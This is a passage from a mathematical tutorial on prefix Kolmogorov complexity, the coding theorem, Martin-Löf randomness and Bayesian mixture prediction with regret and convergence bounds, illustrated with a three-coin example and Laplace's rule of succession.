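Plain programs are a problem because they carry information in their length as well as in their bits. If we number the strings ε, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, … from 0 upwards, 10 has number 5. A machine can read the input 01101, count its five bits, and print 10 followed by the input, so a five-bit program describes the seven-bit string 1001101. Plain programs are also awkward to combine. A machine that reads 0000 cannot determine whether it is 00 followed by 00 or 0 followed by 000.

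Prefix-free programs, which also appear in the definition of Ω, solve both problems. Hutter's machine for such programs reads its input tape in one direction only, and the tape has no blank to mark the end. If the machine halts after reading exactly p, it does the same on any longer input that begins with p, so no other halting program can begin with p. There is a universal machine of this kind, and the proof of the invariance theorem also works for these machines. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes this universal prefix machine print x and halt. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Levin and Péter Gács introduced it in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975.

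The Kraft inequality states that for any prefix-free set of strings p,

the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) is at most 1.

The proof is the same argument that shows Ω is at most 1. The intervals Γₚ lie between 0 and 1 and have lengths 2^(−ℓ(p)). They cannot overlap, because a sequence in two of them would begin with both strings, and the shorter string would be a prefix of the longer one. Their lengths therefore add up to at most 1. Different strings have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^(−K(x)) of all strings also add up to at most 1.

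Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free set of strings with those lengths. We can find one by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and cutting intervals of the corresponding sizes from the line between 0 and 1, starting at the left. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the intervals start at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. In binary these are 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111, and the digits after the point give the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. We can also choose the strings as the lengths arrive one at a time, in any order. Shen's method for doing this keeps a list of free intervals, all of different sizes, and cuts each new interval from the smallest free one that can hold it.

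Marking the end of a program has a price. One method is to write the length of x in binary, double each bit, add 01, and then write x itself. The string 10110 has length 5, or 101 in binary, so it becomes 110011 01 10110. The machine reads pairs of bits until it reaches the unequal pair 01, and then knows that five more bits follow. This shows that

K(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + 2 log ℓ(x) + c.

The same method turns a plain program into a prefix-free one, so K(x) exceeds C(x) by at most 2 log C(x) + c. Prefix-free programs can be concatenated without separators, so K(xy) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + c.

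### Zeros, digits of π and coin flips

A program that prints n zeros needs a fixed set of instructions and the number n. In binary, 1,000,000 has 20 digits, and the self-delimiting code above adds 12 bits to mark the end, so encoding the number takes 32 bits. A program that prints the first million binary digits of π needs the same 32 bits and a somewhat longer set of instructions.

| A million bits | Shortest obvious description | Length in bits |
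| --- | --- | --- |
| zeros | "print n zeros", and n | 32 + c |
| binary digits of π | "print n digits of π", and n | 32 + c |
| coin flips | "print the following", and the string | 1,000,042 + c |

The first two figures are only upper bounds. A program can be shorter if it writes a million as 10⁶. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that "one billion" takes fewer words than most numbers of about the same size.

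The coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the obvious one. There are at most 2ᵐ prefix-free programs of up to m bits, because each contributes at least 2⁻ᵐ to the sum in the Kraft inequality, which is at most 1. The probability that a million coin flips have a complexity of 999,980 or less is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

### Why no program can compute K

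Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every x. We could then write another program that contains it and a number m. This second program goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least m. Such a string exists because only finitely many strings have complexity below m.

If the fixed part of the program, which is everything except m, takes 10,000 bits, we can choose m = 20,000. This number has 15 binary digits, and its self-delimiting code has 25 bits. The whole program then has 10,025 bits and prints a string whose shortest program has at least 20,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If the fixed part were longer, a larger m would lead to the same contradiction, because m grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write it.

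Shen describes this as a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". That phrase has twelve words itself, so it seems to define the number. The version for K is not a paradox, because it only shows that no program can compute K.

A slight change to the argument shows that if a program outputs lower bounds on complexity for some strings and is never wrong, there is a largest bound it can ever output. If its bounds could be arbitrarily large, we could search for the first string with a bound above m and reach the same contradiction. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that flipping a coin is a better way to obtain complex strings. As n grows, n flips give a string with complexity above n/2 with overwhelming probability. No program that receives n and prints n bits can keep the complexity of its output above n/2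 as n grows, because n and the fixed program are enough to describe the output.

K is nevertheless upper semicomputable. An algorithm can start with the length of a program that contains x and prints it, then dovetail all shorter programs and lower the estimate whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints x and halts. The estimate eventually reaches K(x).

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

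Chaitin's theorem is about formal theories, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic, that can express statements of the form "K(x) > n". If a program can list such a theory's theorems, and all of them are true, then there is a constant L such that the theory does not prove "K(x) > n" for any string x and any n ≥ L.

The proof is the Berry argument again. Suppose a program contains n, goes through the theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > n", and then prints x. Its length is about log n + 2 log log n + c, which is less than n once n is large enough. If the theory proved such a statement for an n that large, the program would print a string x with K(x) > n despite having fewer than n bits.

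Shen's rough estimate is that L does not exceed 100,000 for most natural choices of the theory and the machine. If we flip a coin a million times, the probability that the result has a plain complexity of 100,000 or less is below 2^(−899,999). So its complexity is almost certainly above 100,000, but neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove this. True upper bounds, however, can be proved, because if K(x) ≤ n, some program of at most n bits prints x, and the record of its run is a proof. The theorem also implies a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, since it gives infinitely many true statements that the theory cannot prove.

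### Conditional complexity and the chain rule

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest prefix-free program that prints x when given y as input. Extra information lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant c, so K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + c. The complexity K(x, y) of a pair is the complexity of a single string that encodes both x and y.

For probabilities, the chain rule is μ(xy) = μ(x) · μ(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and complexities obey a similar rule:

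K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to an error of order log K(x, y).

Suppose x consists of 1,000 coin flips and y of the first 500 of them. Then K(x) is about 1,000 and K(y|x) is close to 0, while K(y) and K(x|y) are each about 500. The sums K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) are therefore both about 1,000. Rearranging them shows that K(x) − K(x|y) and K(y) − K(y|x) are equal up to the same error, so x contains as much information about y as y does about x.

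One half of the rule is easy. A program for x followed by a program that turns x into y is a description of the pair, so K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x) + c. The other half needs a counting argument, which Kolmogorov and Levin first found for plain complexity:

1. Let k be the complexity of the pair (x, y), and list all pairs with complexity at most k. There are at most 2ᵏ of them.
2. Suppose that about 2ᵇ of these pairs have x as their first member. Given x, we can specify y by its position among these pairs, which takes about b bits.
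3. At most about 2ᵏ⁻ᵇ strings can be the first member of so many pairs. We can specify x by its position among these strings, which takes about k − b bits.
4. The two descriptions together take about k bits, so K(x) + K(y|x) is at most about k. The logarithmic error pays for telling the program the values of k and b.

For prefix complexity there is an exact version, in which the error is only a constant:

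K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x, K(x)) ± c.

The condition has to include K(x) because K(x) cannot be computed from x. Suppose y is K(x). The shortest program for x also gives y, which is the program's length, so K(x, y) is within a constant of K(x). If the condition contained only x, the formula would add K(K(x)|x) to K(x). According to Grünwald and Vitányi, this term can be as large as log n − log log n for a string of length n, so the error is not bounded by a constant.

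### The coding theorem

Feed the universal prefix machine with coin flips, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints exactly x and halts. This is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print x. Adding up m(x) over all strings gives Chaitin's Ω. The coding theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* credits to Levin, states that

K(x) = −log m(x) ± c.

The shortest program for x has probability 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least this large. Surprisingly, all the other programs for x together increase the probability by at most a constant factor. If 1,024 different programs of 110 bits print x, they contribute 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to m(x), so by the theorem, some program of at most 100 + c bits also prints x.

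The proof constructs this program with the converse of the Kraft inequality. Dovetailing gives approximations from below to m(x) for every x. Whenever the largest power of 1/2 below the approximation to m(x) reaches a new value 2⁻ᵏ, x gets a new codeword of k + 1 bits. The codewords for x have different lengths, so the sum of 2 to the power of minus their lengths is less than m(x). The total for all strings is therefore less than 1, which leaves room for every codeword. The last codeword for x has at most −log m(x) + 2 bits, and a fixed program can decode it by repeating the procedure.

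The probability m(x) is also at least a constant times any other computable probability. Let f assign probabilities to separate strings so that they add up to at most 1, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. With probability 2^(−K(f)), the coin flips begin with this program, and a fixed routine can then use the remaining flips to draw a string according to f. So m(x) ≥ 2^(−K(f) − c) f(x). In terms of complexity,

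K(x) ≤ −log f(x) + K(f) + c.

Solomonoff's prior M differs from m because it also counts programs that print more than x or never halt, as long as their output begins with x.

### Entropy, running time and file size

The Shannon entropy of a source is the expected value of −log f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the source produces the string x. It is a property of the source, not of any particular string. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, although each message could have an arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. They also quote Kolmogorov, who thought that Shannon's theory suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to a single novel.

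Averaging complexity over the source brings the two notions together. If f is computable and has entropy H, then

H ≤ average of K(x) ≤ H + K(f) + c.

Averaging the last formula of the coding theorem section over x gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because shortest programs form a prefix-free code. The entropy minus the average complexity is the average of log(2^(−K(x))/f(x)). Since the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the sum of all 2^(−K(x)), which the Kraft inequality bounds by log 1 = 0. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) credits the result to Thomas Cover, Gács and Robert Gray.

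A coin with θ = 0.7 has an entropy of about 0.881 bits per toss. A million tosses have an average complexity of about 881,000 bits, and the error is tiny because the coin is easy to describe. K(f) can also be large. If f gives probability 1 to a single complex string x, the entropy is 0 and the average complexity is K(x). The inequality still holds because any program for f contains enough information to find x.

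Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. The shortest program for x determines K(x) even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. No computable function of x can bound the running time of this program, since otherwise we could compute K(x) by running programs in order of length, each for that long, until one produced x. Versions of K with a fixed time limit are computable.

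A practical compressor gives an upper bound on K(x): the size of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor and a few bits to mark where the parts end. This bound can be far too high. Ordinary compressors look for repeated passages and uneven frequencies, which the binary digits of π do not seem to have, so they would leave a million digits at about their original size. Compressed sizes are still useful for comparing strings. Hutter's slides describe how Rudi Cilibrasi and Vitányi measured the similarity of two texts by how much one helps to compress the other. They used this measure to reconstruct an evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from mitochondrial DNA and a family tree of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

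### Martin-Löf randomness

Incompressibility is a matter of degree for finite strings, but randomness has a sharp definition for infinite sequences. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined it using tests for regularities. A test is a program that, for each k, lists strings whose cylinder sets have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ under the uniform measure. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with one of the strings listed for that k.

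For example, one test checks for a 0 in every even place. For each k, it lists the 2ᵏ strings of length 2k that have this property. Each string has probability 2⁻²ᵏ, so their total probability is 2⁻ᵏ. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. The sequences that fail a given test have probability 0, and there are only countably many tests, so a fair coin produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

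The definition does not mention description length, but it is equivalent to incompressibility. A sequence x₁x₂x₃… is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant d such that

K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − d for every n.

Suppose first that no such d exists, so that for every d the sequence has a prefix u with K(u) < ℓ(u) − d. For each d, these strings u have a total probability of less than 2⁻ᵈ, because 2^(−ℓ(u)) < 2⁻ᵈ × 2^(−K(u)) and the weights 2^(−K(u)) add up to at most 1. A program can list the strings for each d, since it can approximate K from above, so the sets of strings form a test that the sequence fails.

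Now suppose the sequence fails some test. For each d = 1, 2, 3, …, we reserve a codeword of ℓ(u) − d bits for each string u that the test lists for k = 2d. The Kraft sum for a given d is at most 2ᵈ × 2⁻²ᵈ = 2⁻ᵈ, so the total over all d is at most 1, and the codewords exist. The sequence begins with one of these strings for every d, so some of its prefixes can be compressed by arbitrarily many bits.

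Plain complexity would not work here, because no sequence would count as random. For any k, the first k bits of a sequence encode a number r under the earlier numbering of strings. The next r bits are then enough to describe the whole prefix up to that point, because their length gives r, and r gives the first k bits. Every sequence therefore has infinitely many prefixes with C(x₁…xₙ) ≤ n − log n + c.

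Random sequences have all the properties that a test can check. For example, the proportion of 1s tends to 1/2. If it were at least 0.7 in infinitely many prefixes, each of these prefixes would have a description of about 0.881n bits, where n is its length, which is too short for a random sequence.

A computable sequence is never random, since n and a fixed program describe its first n bits. An uncomputable sequence can fail to be random too. Let the nth bit be 1 if program n halts on a blank tape and 0 otherwise. We can compute the first million bits from the number 1,000,000 and the number of 1s among them, each of which takes at most 20 binary digits. We run the first million programs in parallel until that many have halted. The programs still running will never halt, so their bits are 0.

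The binary digits of Ω contain the same kind of information far more compactly. The first n digits are enough to find every halting program of at most n bits, so we can use them to print a string that none of these programs prints. That string has complexity above n, so the first n digits of Ω must have complexity at least n − c. Ω is therefore Martin-Löf random, even though a program can approximate it from below.

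### The complexity of a measure

The hypotheses of a universal agent are measures, so the definition of K has to extend to them. K(μ) is the length of the shortest prefix-free program that, given a string x and a number k, outputs μ(x) to within 2⁻ᵏ. For a lower semicomputable semimeasure, the program instead outputs values that converge to μ(x) from below.

The uniform measure has a very short program, since μ(x) is 2^(−ℓ(x)). If μ gives probability 1 to the binary digits of π, K(μ) is essentially the length of the shortest program that prints these digits forever. A coin whose probability θ has 100 binary digits chosen at random almost certainly needs about 100 bits more than a fair coin. If θ is uncomputable, K(μ) is infinite.

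K(μ) is even harder to find than K(x). We can approximate K(x) from above by searching for shorter programs, because we can confirm that a program prints x by running it until it halts. This method fails for K(μ), because confirming that a shorter program specifies the same measure μ would require comparing probabilities for infinitely many strings.

Different computable measures have different shortest programs, and these programs are prefix-free, so the Kraft inequality still applies and the weights 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1 over all computable measures. An agent can use them as prior weights. The coin with 100 random digits then starts with roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the fair coin.

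## Bayesian updating on a sequence of observations

Bayesian updating, the rule an agent uses to change its prior weights, follows from the definition of conditional probability. The resulting forecasts have a guarantee that holds for every sequence of observations.

### Mixtures and posterior weights

Suppose a bag contains three coins, which show 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws a coin at random, so each has a prior weight of 1/3, and tosses it four times without revealing which coin it is. The results are 1, 1, 0, 1, and we want the probability that the next toss also shows 1.

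The probability of drawing the coin μ and then tossing the string x with it is w(μ)μ(x). Adding this up over all the hypotheses gives the total probability of x:

ξ(x) = the sum of w(μ)μ(x) over all hypotheses μ.

This is the Bayesian mixture. It is itself a measure, because both equations for measures still hold after averaging with weights that add up to 1. The formula also works for an infinite list of hypotheses.

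Dividing the probability of "μ and x" by the probability of x gives the conditional probability of μ given x, called the posterior weight of μ:

w(μ|x) = w(μ)μ(x)/ξ(x).

This is Bayes's theorem. For x = 1101 the calculation is as follows:

| Coin | Prior weight w(μ) | μ(1101) | w(μ)μ(1101) | Posterior weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.0064 | 0.0021 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 0.365 |
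| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.1024 | 0.0341 | 0.598 |

The fourth column adds up to ξ(1101) = 0.0571, and dividing each of its entries by this total gives the last column.

The mixture's forecast that the next bit is b is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Since μ(xb) = μ(x)μ(b|x), we can rewrite it as an average of the hypotheses' own forecasts:

ξ(b|x) = the sum of w(μ|x)μ(b|x) over all hypotheses μ.

In the example, the probability of another 1 is 0.037 × 0.2 + 0.365 × 0.5 + 0.598 × 0.8, or about 0.668. It lies between 0.5 and 0.8 because four tosses leave real doubt about which of those two coins is in use.

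### Updating one bit at a time

An agent that receives its observations one by one does not have to start again from the prior each time. When a new bit b arrives after x, it can multiply each current weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to b, and then divide by the mixture's own probability for b so that the weights still add up to 1:

w(μ|xb) = w(μ|x) · μ(b|x)/ξ(b|x).

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the new bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

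| Tosses so far | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.8 | Probability of 1 next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.620 |
| 11 | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| 110 | 0.112 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.601 |
| 1101 | 0.037 | 0.365 | 0.598 | 0.668 |

The last row matches the calculation that used all four tosses at once. The two methods always agree because applying the one-step rule once for each bit multiplies w(μ) by the product of the bits' conditional probabilities under μ and divides it by the product of those under ξ. By the chain rule, the first product is μ(x) and the second is ξ(x), so the result is w(μ)μ(x)/ξ(x). Hutter gives the same proof in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* and remarks that the one-step form is probably better for understanding how the mixture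 learns.

For coins, the order of the tosses does not affect the final weights. Each 1 multiplies the ratio between the weights of the 0.8 coin and the 0.2 coin by 4, and each 0 divides it by 4, so three 1s and one 0 leave it at 16 in any order. For hypotheses with memory, such as "the next bit repeats the last one with probability 0.9", the order matters.

### Log loss as code length

To compare predictors, we score them by log loss. If a forecast gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its log loss is −log₂ p. The loss is 0 if the forecast was certain and correct, 1 if p was 1/2, and infinite if the forecast ruled out the bit that occurred.

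Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so log losses add up. The total loss of a predictor μ on x is therefore −log μ(x), however the loss is divided among the individual forecasts. In the example, the mixture's four losses are 1, 0.690, 1.706 and 0.734, which add up to 4.130, the same as −log 0.0571.

The total log loss, −log μ(x), is also the length in bits of a compressed version of x, to within one bit. For a fixed n, each string x of n symbols can be given a codeword of −log μ(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. The sum of 2 to the power of minus these lengths is at most the sum of all μ(x), which is 1, so a prefix-free code with these lengths exists by the converse of the Kraft inequality. Rounding adds less than one bit to the entire string, even if it has a million symbols. The string 1101 takes 5 bits with the mixture's code and 4 with the 0.8 coin's, so neither code makes this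 short string any shorter.

Conversely, any prefix-free code with lengths L(x) assigns the probabilities 2^(−L(x)), which add up to at most 1. Sterkenburg warns that, given this correspondence, a string is compressible only relative to a particular code, just as it is probable only relative to a particular distribution.

### The regret bound

The regret of the mixture relative to a hypothesis μ is its extra loss, log(μ(x)/ξ(x)). An upper bound takes two steps.

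1. ξ(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w(μ)μ(x). Therefore ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x), which means that ξ dominates μ.
2. Dividing by ξ(x) and w(μ) gives μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 1/w(μ). The regret is therefore at most −log w(μ).

With three equally weighted coins, the bound is log 3, or about 1.58 bits. On 1101, the 0.8 coin does best, with a loss of 3.288 bits. The mixture loses 4.130 bits, so its regret is 0.84 bits. Its regret relative to the fair coin, which loses exactly 4 bits, is 0.13 bits. The 0.2 coin loses 7.288 bits, over 3 bits more than the mixture.

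The formula for posterior weights implies that μ(x)/ξ(x) equals w(μ|x)/w(μ), so the regret is the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of μ has grown. The weight of the 0.8 coin rose from 0.333 to 0.598, which gives a regret of log(0.598/0.333) = 0.84 bits, as before. The regret can reach the bound of 1.58 bits only if the coin's weight rises to 1.

The bound does not grow with the length of the sequence. After a million tosses, the mixture's total loss is at most 1.58 bits more than that of the best of the three coins, or less than two millionths of a bit per toss. With unequal weights, the bound is different for each weight. If one coin starts with a weight of 0.9 and the other two with 0.05 each, the bound is 0.15 bits for the first coin and 4.32 bits for each of the others. With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), the bound for μ is K(μ) bits.

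The proof makes no assumption about where x came from. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, uses this to reinterpret the hypotheses as a pool of competing predictors. Someone using a mixture then doesn't have to believe that any of them is the true source, only that it would be good to predict nearly as well as the best of them. He also points out that this gives a reason for the Bayesian update rule without relying on any theory of belief, though only for log loss. Under other loss functions, a comparable guarantee may not exist, and where it does, it requires a different rule.

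A mixture can predict almost as well as the best hypothesis in its pool and still predict poorly. On the sequence 010101…, the fair-coin hypothesis predicts better than the other two, so the mixture's forecasts tend to 1/2 and it keeps losing about one bit per toss. A short program could predict this sequence perfectly, but none of the three hypotheses describes the alternating pattern.

### The halving argument

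If the true hypothesis μ is deterministic, we can also bound the number of wrong predictions. Let the predictor name whichever bit the mixture considers more probable, and choose either if they are equally probable. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2 under ξ, so ξ(x) falls to half its previous value or less. It starts at 1 and never rises. After m errors it is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. But ξ(x) can never fall below w(μ), since μ(x) is 1 for every prefix x of the true sequence. So 2⁻ᵐ ≥ w(μ), and

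m ≤ log(1/w(μ)).

The other hypotheses may be random or deterministic. Hutter relied on this halving in his 2000 paper on AIXI and found that it doesn't apply to an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

If there are N deterministic hypotheses with equal weights, the mixture predicts by majority vote among those that have made no mistake so far. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) presents this as the Halving algorithm. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so there are at most log₂ N errors, or nine for a thousand hypotheses. In general, no predictor can do better. For example, if the hypotheses are the 2ᵏ sequences made of any k bits followed by 0s, then for any prediction method, one of these sequences contradicts all of its first k predictions, which gives at least k = log₂ 2ᵏ errors.

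Voting is often impossible in practice because there are too many voters. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence 01101001… has a 1 in place t, counting from 0, exactly when t has an odd number of 1s in binary. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, can compute this bit by reading the digits of t, with two states that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. There are 64 two-state automata of this kind (16 ways to choose the transitions and 4 ways to choose the outputs), so a vote among them makes at most six errors, however long the sequence. For automata with 100 states the bound is still only 1,428 errors, but more than 10⁴³⁰ automata would have to vote.

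In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) looks for predictors that a computer could run and that have similar guarantees. One of them works for sequences in which an automaton with m states can compute each symbol from the base-k digits of its position, read from right to left. This predictor makes at most a constant times km log(km) log n errors on the first n symbols. Apart from the constant, this bound exceeds the one for voting mainly by a factor of log n. The predictor builds a table of the automaton's transitions as it goes, and its memory use grows only polynomially with m and log n.

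### Laplace's rule

Three possible values are too few for a real coin, whose probability θ could be any number between 0 and 1. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, studied how to infer an unknown chance from past successes and failures. His essay on the problem was published in 1763, two years after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the same kind of problem about a decade later, apparently independently.

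Suppose every value of θ is equally likely at first. The sum over hypotheses becomes an integral, and for a string of n bits with s ones and f zeros the mixture is

ξ(x) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ dθ = s! f!/(n + 1)!

We can obtain this value without calculus. Suppose we choose n + 1 random numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We call the first θ, and for each of the others we write 1 if it is smaller than θ and 0 if it is larger. Given θ, this produces n independent tosses of a coin with probability θ. When we sort the numbers, θ is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, so the number of ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, n. Each count therefore has probability 1/(n + 1), which the strings with that count share equally. There are n!/(s! f!) strings with s ones, and dividing 1/(n + 1) by this number gives the formula.

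Appending a 1 to x and dividing the two probabilities gives Laplace's rule of succession:

ξ(1|x) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

For 1101, this is 4/6, or about 0.667, very close to the 0.668 from the three coins.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, which gave him 1,826,213 sunrises and a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215 for the next one. Critics found the number absurd, and one pointed out that the same reasoning gives a ten-year-old a probability of 11/12 of living another year and an eighty-year-old 81/82. Rathmanner and Hutter note that Laplace immediately added that his figure applied only to someone who knew nothing else about how the sun rises. The rule also assumes independent trials with a constant probability, and these assumptions don't hold for human survival.

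The regret bound needs a change here, because a single value of θ has no positive weight to put into it. The ratio between a coin's probability for x and the mixture's is

(n + 1) · n!/(s! f!) · θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ.

Everything after the factor n + 1 is the probability that the coin shows s ones in n tosses, which cannot exceed 1. The regret is therefore at most log(n + 1). This bound grows slowly. After a million tosses, the mixture has lost at most 20 bits more than the best possible coin.

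Bruno de Finetti proved a kind of converse in 1937. If, at every length, a forecaster's probability for a string depends only on how many ones it contains, then the forecaster's measure is a mixture of coins under some prior over θ. De Finetti concluded that there was no need to speak of an unknown true probability, since judging that order doesn't matter is enough. Sterkenburg also reads the theorem as showing that anyone who ignores order is in effect assuming independent tosses of a fixed coin.

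### Hypotheses with prior zero

Updating multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts with weight 0 stays there whatever happens. A very small positive weight can still grow. Suppose the 0.8 coin starts with a millionth of the weight of the fair coin. If the 0.8 coin is the one in use, its weight relative to the fair coin grows by about 0.278 bits per toss on average, so the two weights become equal after about 72 tosses.

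Laplace's prior gives weight 0 to each individual value of θ, including θ = 1. If 1 stands for a black raven and 0 for a raven of any other colour, θ = 1 means that each raven is black with probability 1. After a million black ravens and no others, the posterior weight of θ = 1 is still 0. The agent does expect the next few ravens to be black. After n black ravens and no others, the probability that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). With n = 1,000, this is 0.99 for the next ten ravens but only 0.001 for the next million, and it tends to 0 as k grows.

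One remedy is to put half the prior weight on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly. The posterior weight of θ = 1 after n black ravens is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.99 after a hundred. A single white raven reduces it to 0, and from then on the forecasts follow Laplace's rule. Rathmanner and Hutter object that this favours one generalization arbitrarily, because θ = 0, θ = 1/2 or even θ = 1/π might deserve the same treatment. Only countably many values can have positive weight, because at most n of them can have a weight of 1/n or more, and there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to all the computable values.

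Weights can also reach 0 during updating. A deterministic hypothesis that is right a million times and then wrong once has weight 0 from then on, even if the one exception was a recording error. To protect against this, the list has to include a version of the hypothesis that allows for occasional errors.

### Averaging or selecting

A scientist usually wants a single theory, not a weighted list. Minimum description length, in its simplest form, selects the hypothesis with the smallest value of

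−log w(μ) − log μ(x).

The first term is the length of a codeword for the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data in the code based on that hypothesis. To be selected over a simpler hypothesis, a more complicated one must shorten the encoded data by at least as many bits as it adds to the codeword. The sum of the two terms equals −log(w(μ)μ(x)), so minimizing it selects the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight.

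For the string 1101, the two-part description takes 8.87 bits with the 0.2 coin, 5.58 with the fair coin and 4.87 with the 0.8 coin. The method therefore selects the 0.8 coin and forecasts another 1 with probability 0.8, compared with 0.668 under the mixture. The mixture's code for the same data takes 4.13 bits before rounding. This code is never longer than the two-part description, because ξ(x) sums all the terms w(μ)μ(x), while selection keeps only the largest.

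Selection can also make far more errors than a majority vote. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s, and false hypothesis n, for each n from 1 to 999, differs from it only in place n. The true hypothesis and the 999 false ones have equal weight. If ties go to the false hypothesis with the lowest number, selection makes 999 errors in a row. The majority vote makes no errors before place 999, where only two hypotheses remain and the vote is tied, so it makes at most one error.

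The difference disappears once a single hypothesis has nearly all the posterior weight. Solomonoff suggested in 1964 that this happens on very long strings. It can fail to happen when several hypotheses make the same or nearly the same predictions, because the data then cannot separate them, but in that case the choice hardly affects the forecast. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the two approaches to much older advice. The Greek philosopher Epicurus recommended keeping every theory consistent with the observations, while Ockham's razor, in its common reading, keeps only the simplest. A mixture with larger weights for simpler hypotheses combines the two, since it keeps every consistent hypothesis but favors the simpler ones.

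### What coherence does and does not settle

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 both to rain tomorrow and to no rain should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They then spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the argument less than rigorous because it assumes that beliefs fix betting behaviour, whereas a poker player who bluffs bets against their own beliefs for good reasons. They prefer a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946. It assumes that degrees of belief are real numbers and that, for example, the belief in "B and C" depends smoothly on the belief in B and the belief in C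 given B. The rules for combining beliefs must then be those of probability.

Both arguments concern whether beliefs are consistent with each other, and very different priors pass this test. If the 0.2 coin starts with a weight of 0.98 and the other two with 0.01 each, the probability of another 1 after the data 1101 is 0.30, compared with 0.67 under equal weights. Both forecasters are coherent, and so is the uniform measure, even though it never learns from any data.

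Coherence at a single moment doesn't establish how beliefs should change either. The axioms determine the conditional probability w(μ|x), but they don't require an agent who has just seen x to adopt that value as its new weight for μ. Sterkenburg notes that even Bayesians disagree about whether the updating rule is a core principle. Simon Huttegger regards it as one, but the philosopher Colin Howson did not.

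The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped that further requirements of rationality would narrow the choice of prior. One of his families of rules replaces Laplace's formula with (s + a)/(n + a + b) for positive numbers a and b. With a = b = 100, the probability of a 1 after 1101 is 0.505, because it takes hundreds of tosses to move the forecast far from 1/2. After a million tosses with 700,000 ones, this rule and Laplace's both give 0.700 to three decimal places. Carnap thought that far fewer priors satisfied all his axioms than were coherent, but there were still infinitely many. In his last work on the subject, he left open whether later axioms would reduce them to one.

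## When a Bayesian predictor converges to the truth

The regret bound holds on every sequence, but it only compares a mixture with its own hypotheses. If one of these hypotheses, μ, is the true source, the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities, and their expected total error over all time is finite. Whether its probabilities for the distant future also become accurate depends on the relation between the mixture and μ. If the true source is not among the hypotheses, the posterior probability of a false hypothesis can approach 1.

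### Divergence and total variation distance

After the record x, let μ(b|x) be the true probability that the next bit is b, and let ξ(b|x) be the forecast. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

d(x) = μ(0|x) ln(μ(0|x)/ξ(0|x)) + μ(1|x) ln(μ(1|x)/ξ(1|x)).

This divergence is the average extra log loss from using ξ instead of μ on the next bit. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. If a coin shows 1 with probability 0.8 and the forecast is 0.5, the divergence is 0.193. If the coin is fair and the forecast is 0.8, it is 0.223, so divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, it is 0 only when the forecast is exact, and it is infinite if the forecast rules out a bit that can occur.

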